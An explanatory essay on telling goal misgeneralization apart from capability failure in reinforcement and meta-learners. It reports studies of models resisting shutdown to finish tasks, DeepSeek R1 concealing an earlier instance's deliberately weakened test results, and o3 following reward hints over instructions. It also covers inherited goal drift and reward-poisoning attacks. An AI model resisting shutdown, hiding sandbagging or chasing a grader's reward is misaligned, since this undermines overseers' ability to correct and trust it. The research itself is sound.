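Gopher mostly executed the task well, although it got some sums wrong even with one or two unknowns. In one kind of case, it inferred the wrong task. Nothing in the results suggests that it has a lasting aim to question people. "Ask at least once" is a good summary of what the prompted model does, and calling this a goal is harmless as long as we don't expect it to persist without the prompt.

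### When the context goes out of date

Gopher's prompt was incomplete from the start, but a learner's context can also begin as a good guide and become misleading when the task changes partway through. Run and Ding (2026) survey this problem in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity*. They count a piece of context as valid if using it now leads to decisions at least as good as ignoring it would. By this definition, the age of evidence doesn't determine whether it is valid.

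The survey describes seven ways stale or invalid context causes failures. Three bear most directly on whether to label a failure as one of capability or one of goal. The last column is an interpretation, since the survey doesn't sort failures this way.

| Failure | What happens | Test they suggest | Label it invites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stale imitation | The learner copies behaviour that earned high rewards before the change | Insert old, once-optimal demonstrations after the change | Goal failure |
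| Context inertia | The learner receives new rewards, but a long record of old evidence outweighs them | Vary the amount of old evidence and keep the new evidence fixed | Capability failure |
| Mode collapse | The learner responds to several hidden situations with one familiar behaviour | Score each situation separately and check which ones it confuses | Either |

Stale imitation looks most like a wrong goal because the learner skilfully does what used to be right. But Run and Ding point out that training a model to predict the next action can reward it for copying behaviour from its context even when that behaviour is no longer best. A learner trained this way may copy the old behaviour without pursuing the old objective or any other.

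Context inertia can come from sound reasoning with one bad assumption. The survey writes a learner's belief about the hidden task ξ as

b(ξ) ∝ p(ξ) × ∏ p_ξ(o′, r | o, a)

Here p(ξ) is the prior. The product multiplies, across every step in the context, the probabilities under task ξ of the next observation o′ and reward r after observation o and action a. This treats the whole context as evidence about a single task. In the parcel game, suppose ten demonstrations each favour colour by a factor of 9 before the rule changes to size. The learner then needs ten contrary demonstrations to cancel them and two more to overcome its prior. With 30 old demonstrations, it would need 32 new ones.

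A delay that grows with the amount of old evidence suggests inertia, since a learner with a fixed preference for colour would not show this pattern. But during the delay both learners sort every parcel by colour, so a short test could lead evaluators to classify both as goal failures.

Mode collapse is harder to classify as a capability or goal failure. The learner lacks adaptation skill if it can't tell the situations apart, but a fixed objective becomes more likely if it can tell them apart and still does the same thing in each. Scores alone can't separate these possibilities, because they show which situations the learner treats alike but not whether it recognizes the difference.

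The fault can also lie outside the network. In some systems, a separate program selects, summarizes or retrieves the evidence that the network receives. Run and Ding warn against blaming a model's capacity as soon as it fails after a change in reward. The program may have supplied the wrong evidence, or training may never have included context that went out of date. If the network correctly follows an obsolete instruction that was retrieved for it, the designers need to improve the retrieval system, which they would not learn from classifying the error as a capability failure or a goal failure.

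Language-model agents show a similar weakness. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) tested recent models in a simulated stock-trading environment. Most kept to their assigned goal under direct pressure to abandon it. But when the context began with a record of a weaker agent that had already drifted, the same models often drifted too. Only GPT-5.1 resisted consistently. Models that were better at prioritising higher-ranking instructions were not reliably better at resisting. The goal didn't change in these tests, so this isn't strictly stale imitation, but the learner also has to decide whether to continue the past behaviour in its context.

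### When clearer instructions remove the behaviour

An inferred objective can look like a deep-seated drive. Palisade Research, an AI safety group, reported that some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism that would have interrupted their work on maths problems. One interpretation was self-preservation. In Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025) tested this interpretation on Gemini 2.5 Pro in a similar environment.

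The model had to keep requesting maths tasks and submit all its answers at the end. On its third request, it learned that the next one would shut it down, so complying would stop it from finishing. The researchers counted anything other than an immediate next request as non-compliance, including harmless actions such as looking at the files. They ran each version 1,000 times.

| Version | Immediate compliance |
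|---|---|
| No advance instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| Advance instruction to allow shutdown | 84% |
| Shutdown explicitly takes priority over other instructions | 100% |
| The same, with a warning that the model will be wiped and replaced | 100% |
| Shutdown requested only after the task is finished | 100% |

When the model failed to comply despite the advance instruction, it wrote in its reasoning that it needed to finish the task or save its progress. A model with a drive to survive should also have resisted after the task was over or when it faced being wiped, but this model didn't resist in either case. The clearer instructions also worked for OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, in 500 runs each.

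The clearer prompt also told the model to keep requesting tasks, because it had sometimes treated stopping altogether as the way to accept shutdown. Some of the improvement may have come from correcting that misunderstanding. Also, 1,000 runs without a failure are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 0.3 per cent, at the 95 per cent confidence level.

Palisade's follow-up, *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (2026), covered thirteen models and more than 100,000 trials. It also found that the strength and clarity of the instruction mattered, but its clearer prompts did not eliminate resistance. Rajamanoharan and Nanda tried Palisade's prompts in their own environment and found that they worked less well than their own prompts. They accept that the models may still have a mild preference for self-preservation, but think the environment is too sensitive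 to wording to measure it.

The definition of goal misgeneralization gives an awkward result here. A change of prompt got the model to comply, so by Shah and colleagues' standard it was capable of the intended behaviour all along. Its original behaviour was consistent with another goal, finishing the maths. The evidence that the instructions were ambiguous therefore also helps meet the conditions for a goal failure. Labelling by level avoids this conflict. The model was apparently trying to follow instructions, misjudged which one had priority, and competently pursued the wrong one.

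A commenter on the study thought ambiguity was the wrong explanation, and suggested that the model may have recognized that staying on is useful for almost any task, and complied under the clearer prompt only because it gave explicit instructions more weight. One of the researchers replied that reasoning about this particular task was enough to explain the results, without any general tendency to stay on. In both accounts, the model resisted in order to finish its work. They differ on how readily the same reasoning would reappear in situations the instructions don't cover, and the shutdown experiments don't show which is right about this.

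Sensitivity to the prompt does not always mean that a model was confused, either. In *Why Did My Model Do That?*, Singh, Kroiz and colleagues (2026) had DeepSeek R1 take a simple maths test. R1 found a file containing a note from an earlier instance of itself. That instance had made the questions too easy so that nobody could properly assess the models for use in autonomous weapons. When asked whether it had noticed anything suspicious, R1 hid the tampering in 46.9 per cent of runs. The figure fell to 7.4 per cent when the note came from a whistleblowing developer instead.

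R1 often reasoned that it was the same model and should act consistently with its earlier self. It doubted the note about as often in both versions (12.2 and 16.6 per cent of runs), so greater trust in a note from itself doesn't explain the difference. When the researchers repeatedly regenerated its reasoning to remove sentences about the earlier instance, concealment fell only to 33.0 per cent, so those sentences explain at most part of the effect. Still, R1 seems to have understood the situation and adopted an objective it found there. Changing the note removed most of the concealment, just as clearer instructions removed the shutdown resistance, but R1 had no ambiguous instruction to clarify.

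## Tests that change one part of the situation

Rewording the shutdown instruction and changing the author of R1's note each altered only one feature of a situation. The same method works on agents trained by reinforcement learning. A change is informative when rival explanations predict different behaviour after it, but it can mislead if it also alters something the experimenters didn't mean to change.

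### Moving the coin

In the platform game CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level, gets past enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points for touching a coin, which ends the level. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 generated levels with the coin always at the right end, next to a wall. An agent therefore earned the same reward whether its goal was to get the coin, go right or go to the wall.

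The test placed the coin in random locations the agent could reach. An agent that pursues coins should collect it wherever it is. One that goes right should run past it to the end, and one that has lost its skill should die or get stuck. The trained agent usually ran past the coin and reached the end without trouble.

An agent that runs right will sometimes touch the coin by accident, so Langosco and colleagues also measured how often it would have touched an invisible coin. Even agents trained with the coin always at the end missed the real coin less often than they would have missed an invisible one, which suggests that the coin still attracted them a little. If so, they could detect it in its new position, unlike the invented agent that could no longer see a red ball.

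They also trained new agents with the coin placed randomly in some of the levels. Random placement in just 2 per cent of levels (about 2,000) greatly reduced the misses, and larger shares reduced them further. So a network of this design can easily learn to seek the coin when the coin's position varies in training. But the new agents had trained this way from the start, so their success doesn't show that a little extra training could have redirected the original ones.

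A similar remedy worked less well in a maze where the agent had to find a piece of cheese. When the cheese was always in the top right corner during training, the agent learned to go to the corner. Varying the cheese's position within a region around the corner helped, but the agent kept using the corner as a guide until the region was quite large. One likely reason is that an agent heading for the corner still ends up near the cheese, while an agent that runs past a coin gets nothing.

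Moving the coin does not show whether the agent has learned to "go right" or "go to the wall". To separate the two, Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable. An agent aiming for the wall should stop there or come back after passing through. The agent reached the wall 114 times and kept going right every time. The true exception rate could still be as high as about 2.6 per cent, at the 95 per cent confidence level, but "go to the wall" is clearly a poor description of what the agent does.

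It is a good description of another part of the same system, the critic, which estimates how much reward is still to come. These estimates guide the training of the actor, which chooses the moves. The critic gave much higher estimates at the end of a level than elsewhere, and seeing a coin made no discernible difference. When the wall was permeable, the critic's estimate peaked just before the agent passed through. The critic had learned "go to the wall" while the actor had learned "go right", so anyone who read the agent's goal from its critic would have predicted the wrong behaviour.

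Tests like these can only compare the candidate goals experimenters think of. In another maze, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89 per cent of 102 trials, not counting those where it had to cross the red line to reach the gem. This shows that colour mattered more than shape, but the designers would still have to say which of the two they had meant.

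CoinRun also only partly separates a goal from a habit. The habit "press right, and jump when something is in the way" describes much of the agent's run as well as the goal "get as far right as possible" does. The maze agents' behavior is better evidence of a goal, because no fixed direction leads to the corner in every maze.

None of these agents is a meta-learner. They have no memory and respond only to the current screen, so the results measure task skill, not adaptation skill. A meta-learner might run past the first few coins, then start collecting them after noticing that reaching the end of the level no longer earned a reward. Researchers who repeat the test on a meta-learner should therefore record how its behaviour changes over several levels.

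### Altering the observed reward

Many meta-learners receive their own reward as an input, so experimenters can change the reward an agent observes without changing the reward it earns. Hubinger proposed this test in *Concrete experiments in inner alignment*. Researchers would train an agent that has a memory and sees the reward from its previous step. During the test, they would alter the reward it sees and measure whether it keeps pursuing the old reward or switches to the new one.

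In a comment under the proposal, Hubinger said what he would expect under internalization and under modelling. The table's last column adds explanations he did not discuss.

| What the agent pursues | Hubinger's interpretation | Another explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The old reward, not the new one | Internalization | The agent has learned that its reward input can be wrong |
| The new reward, not the old one | Modelling | The agent wants to do the original task and treats reward as evidence of how |
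| Neither, at least not well | Internalization | The altered rewards resemble no training task, and adaptation breaks down |

Hubinger did not explain why an agent with an internalized goal might pursue neither reward well. Presumably an unfamiliar input could disrupt a network even if the network doesn't depend on that input for its goal. If so, we can't tell whether an agent that pursues neither reward well has an internalized goal or has lost its ability to adapt.

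The proposal includes two comparison agents. One would get no reward input. The other would see in advance the reward for each action it could take next. This agent has nothing to learn from past rewards, so if it ignores the altered numbers, poor learning from experience can't be the reason.

The 2018 study that modeled the prefrontal cortex had already included a small version of the test on a network with memory. A recurrent network with frozen weights chose between a lever with a small certain reward and one with a large risky reward. The researchers raised or lowered a signal that told the network how much better or worse than expected each outcome was. Its choices shifted accordingly, which puts it in the second row of the table. However, as with Gwern's swapped arms, the network never had to choose between the task and the signal.

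Sasnauskas, Yalın and Radanović (2025) ran a more recent and much larger experiment as part of research on security. In *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks*, they falsified the rewards a trained transformer observed during play. The transformer had learned to predict the best action from a record of past actions and rewards. They tested it on bandits with five arms and 500 pulls, where an attacker could add a fixed amount, positive or negative, to each arm's observed reward on 40 per cent of pulls. The attacker was trained to make the agent do as badly as possible, with a penalty for large distortions.

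The agent's regret rose from 11.5 to 59.4 when an attack fed it false rewards. Pulling arms at random would give a regret of about 167, since the best of five arms gives on average 1/3 more reward per pull than a random one. So the agent still learned something about the arms, but the false rewards misled it badly.

Higher regret doesn't show that the agent switched to the new reward. Sasnauskas and colleagues measured regret only against the true rewards, so both confusion and skilful pursuit of the false rewards would raise it. Thompson sampling did even worse under the same attack, with a regret of 97.7 compared with 8.7 without it. People wrote that algorithm, so we know the attack didn't change its goal.

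Scoring the same choices on both the true and the observed rewards would help tell capability failures from goal failures. In a hypothetical bandit, arm A has a true average reward of 0.9 and arm B has 0.6. An attacker subtracts 1.5 from A's observed reward on 40 per cent of pulls, which lowers its observed average to 0.3. Over 500 pulls, an agent that always pulls A has a regret of 0 on the true rewards and 150 on the observed ones. An agent that always pulls B has a regret of 150 on the true rewards and 0 on the observed ones, and one that pulls both arms equally often has 75 on each.

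Sasnauskas and colleagues also trained a version of the agent against attackers, which cut its regret under attack to about 24. This agent often found the truly best arm despite the false rewards, so in Hubinger's test it would look like an agent with an internalized goal. But no arm was best in every game, so its weights couldn't have specified which one to pull. The researchers suggest it had learned to correct for the attacker when inferring which arm was best. An agent can therefore keep pursuing the old reward because it has learned to correct for false rewards in its input.

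The opposite mistake is to assume that an agent values the rewards it follows, when it may only be using them as evidence. *Dopamine-independent effect of rewards on choices through hidden-state inference* describes mice choosing between two ports whose chances of giving a reward depended on a hidden state. The mice used rewards to infer the state, but manipulating their dopamine directly did not cause the same changes in belief. So a reward can change later choices by carrying information, separately from any effect it has as reinforcement.

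#### The same test on language models

A language model normally has no reward input while it works, but researchers can change what it believes about the reward. A model pursuing a grader's approval behaves identically to one pursuing the intended objective whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour. Apollo Research's *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) addresses this problem by fine-tuning two copies of a model on matched sets of invented documents, such as news articles and textbooks, that imply opposite grader preferences. Any difference in how the copies then behave on the same task shows how strongly the model follows the grader. In one example, a model ignored the user's request and answered 4 because it believed the grader rewarded even numbers.

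Comparing two copies cancels out any effects of fine-tuning that are unrelated to the grader, as long as those effects are the same in both copies. In its account of the method, OpenAI considers it unreliable to just tell a model in its prompt what the grader wants, because the model may be suspicious of the claim.

In *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward*, researchers prompted models with an instruction and a hint that a different answer would earn reward. They tested checkpoints (saved versions) from the training of OpenAI's o3, and a late checkpoint followed the hint more often than an early one.

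The researchers changed only the hint's label to test whether the model would follow any hint that stood out as clearly. The model did not follow the hint when the label was "cost" or "loss", but over training it increasingly followed hints with labels such as "score" and "grade". A simple misunderstanding is also unlikely, since the late checkpoint sometimes followed the hint even when the prompt said that doing so would be misaligned.

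The model might still follow reward because it values reward for its own sake, uses it as a means to another goal, or takes it as the best evidence of what its developers really want. One of the researchers wrote in the comments that the right conclusion about the model was "we can't tell what it is", because its long reasoning about the test's purpose would support almost any interpretation.

### Bringing out a latent ability

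Researchers can keep the task the same, tune the model slightly, and see whether it then does what they intended, as Shah and colleagues' definition requires. A skill the model kept should appear after brief fine-tuning or a better prompt, while one it lacks should appear slowly or not at all.

Success after the change is ambiguous because the change may have taught the model the skill. This is a particular problem with a meta-learner, which is designed to learn from whatever its context contains. Suppose researchers show it three games in which the guide is misleading, and in the fourth it leaves the guide. It may have been able to do this all along, or it may have learned how during the three games. The usual assumption that a prompt can't teach a model anything doesn't hold here, because a meta-learner can learn while its weights stay fixed.

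Fine-tuning has the same problem in the outer loop. Sasnauskas and colleagues gave a fully trained agent 20 rounds of further training on 200 bandits, with the correct action supplied for each poisoned record. Its regret rose at first, then fell to less than half of the untuned agent's regret under attack. Someone applying the test might conclude that the original agent could already recognize false rewards and needed only a little more training to use that ability.

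Another of their results makes that unlikely. They also built attackers that adapt to the agent's behaviour as the game goes on.

| Agent | Regret, fixed attacker | Regret, adaptive attacker |
|---|---|---|
| No training against attackers | 61.6 | 97.9 |
| Trained against fixed attackers | 22.8 | 88.1 |
| Trained against adaptive attackers | 38.0 | 37.1 |

Training against fixed attackers helped a great deal against fixed attackers, but against adaptive ones the difference from the untrained agent was within the margin of error. The agent seems to have learned how to handle the attacks it trained on. If training had brought out a general ability to recognize false rewards, the improvement should have carried over better to adaptive attackers.

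This check for transfer is useful more generally, because if fine-tuning on a few cases also improves performance on very different ones, the model probably already had the skill. Two further controls, proposed here, would help with meta-learners. The first is to give the same fine-tuning to a second network of the same design whose training never allowed it to acquire the skill. If both networks improve equally fast, the fine-tuning probably taught the skill. The second, for prompts, is to scramble the rewards in the examples so that they no longer show which behaviour works. If the model still improves, the examples must have triggered an ability it already had.

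Failure to elicit a skill is ambiguous too, because the researchers may have chosen the wrong prompt or stopped too early. Even if they find a latent skill, they still can't tell whether the agent has a wrong goal or a mistaken belief, as the two learners that never leave the guide showed.

#### Counting a fresh system's training steps

A commenter on Mikulik's note wanted a measure of capability that relied less on human judgement, and proposed counting the steps a fresh system needs to match an agent on its inferred reward.

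The measure gives sensible results in simple cases. An agent stuck against a wall behaves as if its goal were to be near the wall, and a fresh system could learn to do the same almost immediately. A fresh system would take much longer to match an agent that navigates every maze to the wrong corner.

This method can fail when the inferred reward describes the agent's mistakes, as with the robot whose clumsy path looked like a strange goal. A new system might need many steps to learn that path, so the clumsy robot would count as highly capable.

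For a fair comparison with a meta-learner, the fresh system would have to do as well as the original in many unfamiliar mazes with its weights fixed, because a new network can memorise the route through one maze without learning to adapt. Meeting that standard could mean repeating the whole of meta-training. Even then, the count would partly measure the training method. Duan and colleagues' network learned to play 50-armed bandits well by imitation but not by reinforcement, so the same behaviour could look easy or impossible to acquire depending on the method.

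The commenter also suggested training the fresh system to copy the agent's actions directly. This avoids inferring a reward, but the commenter noted that it would be harder to tell when the copy had become as competent as the original.

### Tests for learners with memory

Four more tests use the fact that a meta-learner's behaviour depends on what it has encountered during the task. They are proposals, except where a study is named.

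#### Clearing the memory midway

Researchers let the learner settle on a behaviour, then erase its memory and let it continue with the same weights. If it worked out its objective during the task, it should have to work it out again. If its weights specify the objective, it should resume the same behaviour at once.

The test also shows whether old evidence is slowing a learner's switch to a new rule. In the parcel game, a learner that had seen 30 demonstrations of the colour rule needed 32 of the size rule before it switched. If researchers clear its memory when the rule changes, it should need only two, enough to overcome its prior. A learner with a fixed preference for colour would keep sorting by colour even then.

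Wang and colleagues cleared their network's memory before every task, in both training and testing, so such a network has been trained to start tasks with an empty memory but not to continue one after its memory is cleared. Clearing the memory mid-task may also erase the locations of obstacles, and the resulting clumsiness could look like a loss of task skill. Researchers can measure this disruption by clearing the memory in an ordinary task as well. They should also return the learner to its starting position, because its position can preserve information that its memory has lost.

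For a learner that follows a misleading guide, this test alone can't separate a preference for following, a missing skill and misplaced trust. All three come from the weights, so after its memory is empty the learner would follow the guide again in each case. The other three tests do better:

| Test | Preference for following | Missing skill | Misplaced trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lengthen the trial | Leaves if the expected cost comes to exceed the value of following | Keeps following | Leaves eventually, unless its prior is zero |
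| Raise the penalty | Leaves sooner, unless it gives penalties no weight | Keeps following | Leaves sooner, unless its prior is zero |
| Let it find the answer first | Follows anyway | Keeps to the answer | Follows until penalties outweigh its trust |

#### Lengthening the trial

A longer trial gives the learner more evidence. If it leaves the guide after 50 penalties, it can use penalties, even if slowly. If it never leaves, it may be unable to use them, have a prior of zero, or value following the guide more than anything it could lose, and the test can't distinguish between these explanations.

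A limited memory can produce the same result. In the guide game, a learner with a prior of one in a million leaves after seven penalties in a row. If its memory holds only the last six steps, the odds that the guide is misleading never rise above 9⁶ / 1,000,000, or about 0.53. It will keep following the guide however long the trial lasts, and will look as though its prior were zero.

*Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration* (2025) tested transformer agents on three-armed bandits, each of which stayed the same for a block of episodes. Longer blocks let the agents earn more from what they had learned early on, and a shorter memory window sharply reduced their reward. So before lengthening a trial, researchers should check that the learner can remember enough of it.

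In the same experiments, the researchers also changed training so that agents got no credit for rewards in later episodes. The agents still explored, with no appreciable loss of performance. An agent that explores more in a longer trial therefore isn't necessarily exploring to get later reward.

#### Varying the size of the penalty

Increasing the penalties shows how much the learner will give up to keep following. In the guide game, higher stakes had a much larger effect on the learner that valued following than on the one with the false belief. The test therefore works best when following has a limited value for the learner. It can't distinguish a learner with a prior of zero from one that gives penalties no weight.

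In *Doing the right thing for the right reason*, Mao, Reinecke and colleagues (2023) ran a similar test on meta-learned agents with recurrent memories. A tall agent could pick any fruit, while a short one could reach only low fruit and digest only yellow fruit. The tall agent could help by picking yellow fruit and dropping it, but this took time it could have spent eating. The researchers varied how much time helping took by changing the width of a desert between the red and yellow fruit. Some deserts in the test were wider than any in training.

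The researchers trained three tall agents that lost 0.75, 0.5 or 0.25 points of reward for each point of their lead over the short agent, averaged over recent steps. As the desert widened, the agent with the 0.75 penalty helped more than the one with the 0.5 penalty, and the agent with the 0.25 penalty stopped helping altogether. The researchers had set the penalties, so they knew what order to expect, and the test ranked the agents correctly.

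But Mao and colleagues did not conclude that the first agent helped for better reasons, because it might have been inflexible about costs in general. To rule this out, they would have had to vary the cost of a behaviour unrelated to helping, which they had not yet done. They doubted that the agents would pass this test, since even with no short agent present, the agents would probably not notice the difference and change what they did.

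The guide test needs the same control. Researchers could remove the guide and attach the larger penalty to something unrelated, such as stepping on a coloured tile. If the learner ignores that penalty too, researchers can infer little about how it values following from its persistence with the guide. It may never have learned to interpret penalties of that size, particularly if every penalty in training was the same size.

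#### Letting the learner find the answer first

If a learner follows a guide only to find the answer, it no longer needs the guide once it has the answer. In the first phase of this test, the learner works alone until it can reliably repeat the right answer. A misleading guide appears in the second phase and leaves in the third.

A learner that keeps its own answer in the second phase was probably using guides for information, but it might just be repeating what it did before. To check, researchers can run a second version in which the right answer changes and the guide shows the new one. A learner that weighs the evidence should keep its answer in the first version and switch in the second.

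If the learner follows the misleading guide, the third phase helps to explain why. A learner that returns to its own answer after the guide leaves had neither forgotten that answer nor been persuaded that it was wrong. That would be good evidence that the learner follows guides for some reason other than finding the answer, though the reason could be a habit rather than a goal.

A learner that continues with the guide's answer is harder to interpret. It may have concluded that the task had changed, it may have forgotten its own answer, or it may aim to reproduce whatever a guide last showed it. Researchers can test for forgetting by having a guide appear and stand still for the whole second phase.

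MEDAL-ADR went through something like the first two phases when its partner switched to an incorrect route. But the partner had also shown it the correct route, so the experiment didn't show what a learner does when its own rewards have taught it the answer. MEDAL would be a better subject because it did learn to find the order for itself. Researchers could also reward it for predicting, before each move, whether the guide's next sphere will bring a penalty. If it predicted the penalties correctly and still followed the guide, misplaced trust would not explain its behaviour.

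## Scores for goal-directedness and consistency

Researchers must still judge, case by case, whether a learner in experiments like these has a wrong goal. A numerical score could make such judgements easier to repeat and compare across agents. The scores proposed since 2024 measure different things: how well a goal predicts behaviour, how fully a system uses its abilities, whether its choices form a stable ranking, and whether its errors repeat.

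### How well a goal predicts behaviour

The result of the agent-and-device calculation can depend on which devices the observer lists. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) drop the devices and compare each candidate goal with choosing at random. Their score, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), measures how much better we can predict a policy π by assuming that it pursues a utility function U.

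A system can pursue a goal without being good at it. MacDermott and colleagues therefore consider every level of success the system could reach and, for each level, take the policy that reaches it but is otherwise as random as possible. A number β indexes these policies. At β = 0 the policy chooses at random, and as β grows it takes the best action more reliably. MEG uses the β that predicts best:

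MEG_U(π) = max_β E_π [ Σ_t ( log π_β(a_t | s_t) − log(1/n) ) ]

Here s_t and a_t are the situation and the action at step t, n is the number of available actions, and E_π is the average over what the actual policy does.

Suppose a mouse sees cheese on its left or right and moves towards it 80 per cent of the time. The best prediction gives that move a probability of 80 per cent, and its average log-probability is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2, or −0.50. A prediction of 50 per cent for each direction averages ln 0.5, or −0.69. MEG is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always moves towards the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two actions.

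Multiplying the utilities by a positive constant doesn't change the score. Reversing their signs doesn't change it either, because β can be negative. A mouse that always avoids the cheese therefore also scores 0.69. MEDAL-ADR does far worse than chance with a misleading partner, so this score might make it look strongly directed at the intended reward. MacDermott and colleagues mention a variant that makes the score negative in such cases.

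When the utility function is unknown, they search a whole class of functions for the highest MEG. They tried both versions in CliffWorld, a small grid where an agent must reach a corner while wind pushes it towards a cliff. Both scores fell towards zero as they mixed more random moves into an optimal policy. When they widened the goal from one square to as many as four, MEG for the true reward fell, because more policies do well when a goal is easy. The search still found a high score, because the optimal policy headed for the nearest goal squares and so fit a narrower goal better than the true one.

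The search can also find a goal when the agent has none. In a hypothetical case, an agent keeps pressing against a wall when any other move would take it to a different square. The goal of staying on that square perfectly predicts nearly every move. With four actions, each such move adds ln 4, or about 1.39, to the score, which is the most any move can add.

For a meta-learner, the choice of variables matters even more. Suppose the better of two arms is A in half the games and B in the other half, and a learner has found the better arm and always pulls it. If U depends only on which arm the learner pulls, MEG is zero. If U also depends on which arm is better in the current game, each pull adds ln 2 to MEG. MacDermott and colleagues make the same point about agents that receive instructions, whose goal-directedness is fully captured only if the variables include the instruction.

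Computing MEG also requires running other policies in the environment, and the result applies only to the situations the policy visits. Two almost identical policies can get very different scores if a single different move at the start leads them to different places. So a high score in training can't show which of two goals an agent will pursue after a shift.

### What a system does with its abilities

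MEG gives a clumsy mouse a lower score than an agile one even if both are after the cheese. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to remove this effect of skill. They define goal-directedness as

GD = (R − R₀) / (R_c − R₀)

where R is the system's average return, R₀ is that of a random policy, and R_c is the best return that a policy with the system's abilities could get. A score of 1 means that the system makes full use of its abilities, and 0 means that it does no better than chance.

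One of their tasks is to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks after taking noisy measurements. With five blocks between 5 and 10 cm high, a random pair averages 15 cm and the tallest pair 17.5 cm. The table shows two invented systems:

| System | Average tower | Best its measuring skill allows | Score against a perfect builder | GD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled but careless | 16.4 cm | 17.0 cm | 0.56 | 0.70 |
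| Unskilled but careful | 15.9 cm | 16.0 cm | 0.36 | 0.90 |

To estimate R_c, Everitt and colleagues asked each model only to estimate a block's height, and recorded its errors. They then simulated a builder that made the same errors but always chose the two blocks it estimated to be tallest. Other tasks required models to divide the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height, to build such towers despite distractions, or to combine all these steps.

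The tests, run in March and April 2025, covered eight models that have all since been superseded. Most were not fully goal-directed, especially when they had to gather information. Every model took fewer measurements when estimating heights was part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, then measured each one only once. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped, but not enough to make it fully goal-directed.

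A low score shows that a model did not use an ability it had, but not why. The model may not have understood how the steps fit together, although its logs usually suggested that it did. It may also have had another aim, such as finishing quickly, which the score doesn't measure because it covers only the goal in the prompt.

Subtasks could measure a meta-learner's task skill and adaptation skill separately. MEDAL can find the order of the spheres without a partner, so researchers could compare its score alone with its score beside a misleading partner. MEDAL-ADR is harder to assess because its abilities are in dispute, and we would have to settle which ones it has before using the formula. Suppose it scores −21.5 beside an anti-expert and a random policy scores 0.5. If we credit it with the ability to find the order, it could have earned about 23.5, as the expert does, and GD is −22/23, or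 −0.96. If we credit it only with moving and copying, the most it could have earned is 1 point, by stopping after the first sphere, and GD is −22/0.5, or −44.

### Preferences outside training

Another approach is to test whether an agent chooses consistently among things it never had to compare in training. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents in small mazes to reach an object with a particular colour and shape. Twelve trained on one goal object, and the other 96 trained on one and then a second. Each maze held only the goal, so the agents never had to choose between objects.

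The test did make them choose. Brown and Young paired 24 objects in all 276 possible ways, including objects in a new colour and two new shapes, and ran each agent 100 times per pair. They gave each object a score for each agent, much like a chess rating, and modelled the agent's choices as

P(A rather than B) = 1 / (1 + e^(score(B) − score(A)))

If an agent prefers A to B by odds of 4 to 1 and B to C by 7 to 3, the model implies that it prefers A to C by 28 to 3, or about 90 per cent of the time. An agent with circular preferences, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, would break this rule.

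Scores fitted to three quarters of the object pairs were 89.73 per cent accurate at predicting which object an agent would choose more often in each remaining pair. Guessing would be 50 per cent accurate. So 24 numbers per agent were enough to predict most of its choices, although training had done nothing to make those choices consistent.

After training on a second goal, the agents kept some attraction to features of the first, and shape generally mattered more than colour. When the two goals shared a feature, training strengthened the agents' preference for it, and they learned less about the new feature. Brown and Young could predict much of this from an agent's training history, using a simple model with a few variables.

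A consistent ranking of unfamiliar objects is good evidence that behaviour outside training can be orderly. It is weaker evidence of a goal, because an agent that heads for whatever looks most like its old target would also rank objects consistently. No particular choice is a misgeneralization either, since nobody had specified which of two unfamiliar objects the agent should prefer.

These agents are not meta-learners. Each training stage had one fixed goal, so they never had to work out the current task, and their preferences changed only when further training changed their weights. Researchers could adapt the test by scoring a meta-learner's preferences after different demonstrations. A ranking that stayed the same whatever the demonstrations showed would suggest a fixed objective or a failure to learn from them.

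### Bias and variance

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether AI failures look more like steady pursuit of a wrong goal or like inconsistent behaviour. They ran the same model on the same question many times and split its error into two parts. Bias is how far its average answer lies from the right one, and variance is how much individual answers scatter around that average. Their score is the share of the error that comes from variance:

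error = bias² + variance

error-incoherence = Σ variance / Σ error

The sums run over all the questions. The next table shows the squared-error version for one invented question with four options, where A is correct. Each answer is coded as 1 for the chosen option and 0 for the others.

| Answers over many runs | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always B | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| A half the time, B half the time | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
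| A 90 per cent, B 10 per cent | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.9 |
| All four equally often | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.5 |

If a model makes only one particular mistake, with probability q, the score is 1 − q, so the model appears more incoherent the rarer the mistake is, even though it makes no other mistakes. A model that guesses blindly also gets the same score as one that alternates between the right answer and a single wrong answer.

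Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general-knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, usually with at least 30 runs each. On all of these, incoherence rose with the length of a model's reasoning or the number of actions it took. Harder questions tend to need more reasoning, so the researchers also compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were more incoherent but about equally accurate.

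Larger Qwen3 models were more coherent than smaller ones on easy questions, but about as coherent or less so on the hardest ones. In a separate experiment, transformers learned to imitate an algorithm that moves step by step towards the minimum of a function. Larger networks reduced bias faster than variance, which Hägele and colleagues took to mean that the networks learned the right objective sooner than they learned to pursue it steadily. Averaging several answers reduced the variance in proportion to the number of answers and left the bias unchanged.

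### Replies and later models

Critics objected first to the word "incoherent". In the forum post *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, RobertM pointed out that a broken model that gives the same answer to everything would count as perfectly coherent. He also argued that bias from a lack of ability differs from bias towards a wrong goal. In the experiment where networks imitated an algorithm, for example, the small networks were too weak to follow it.

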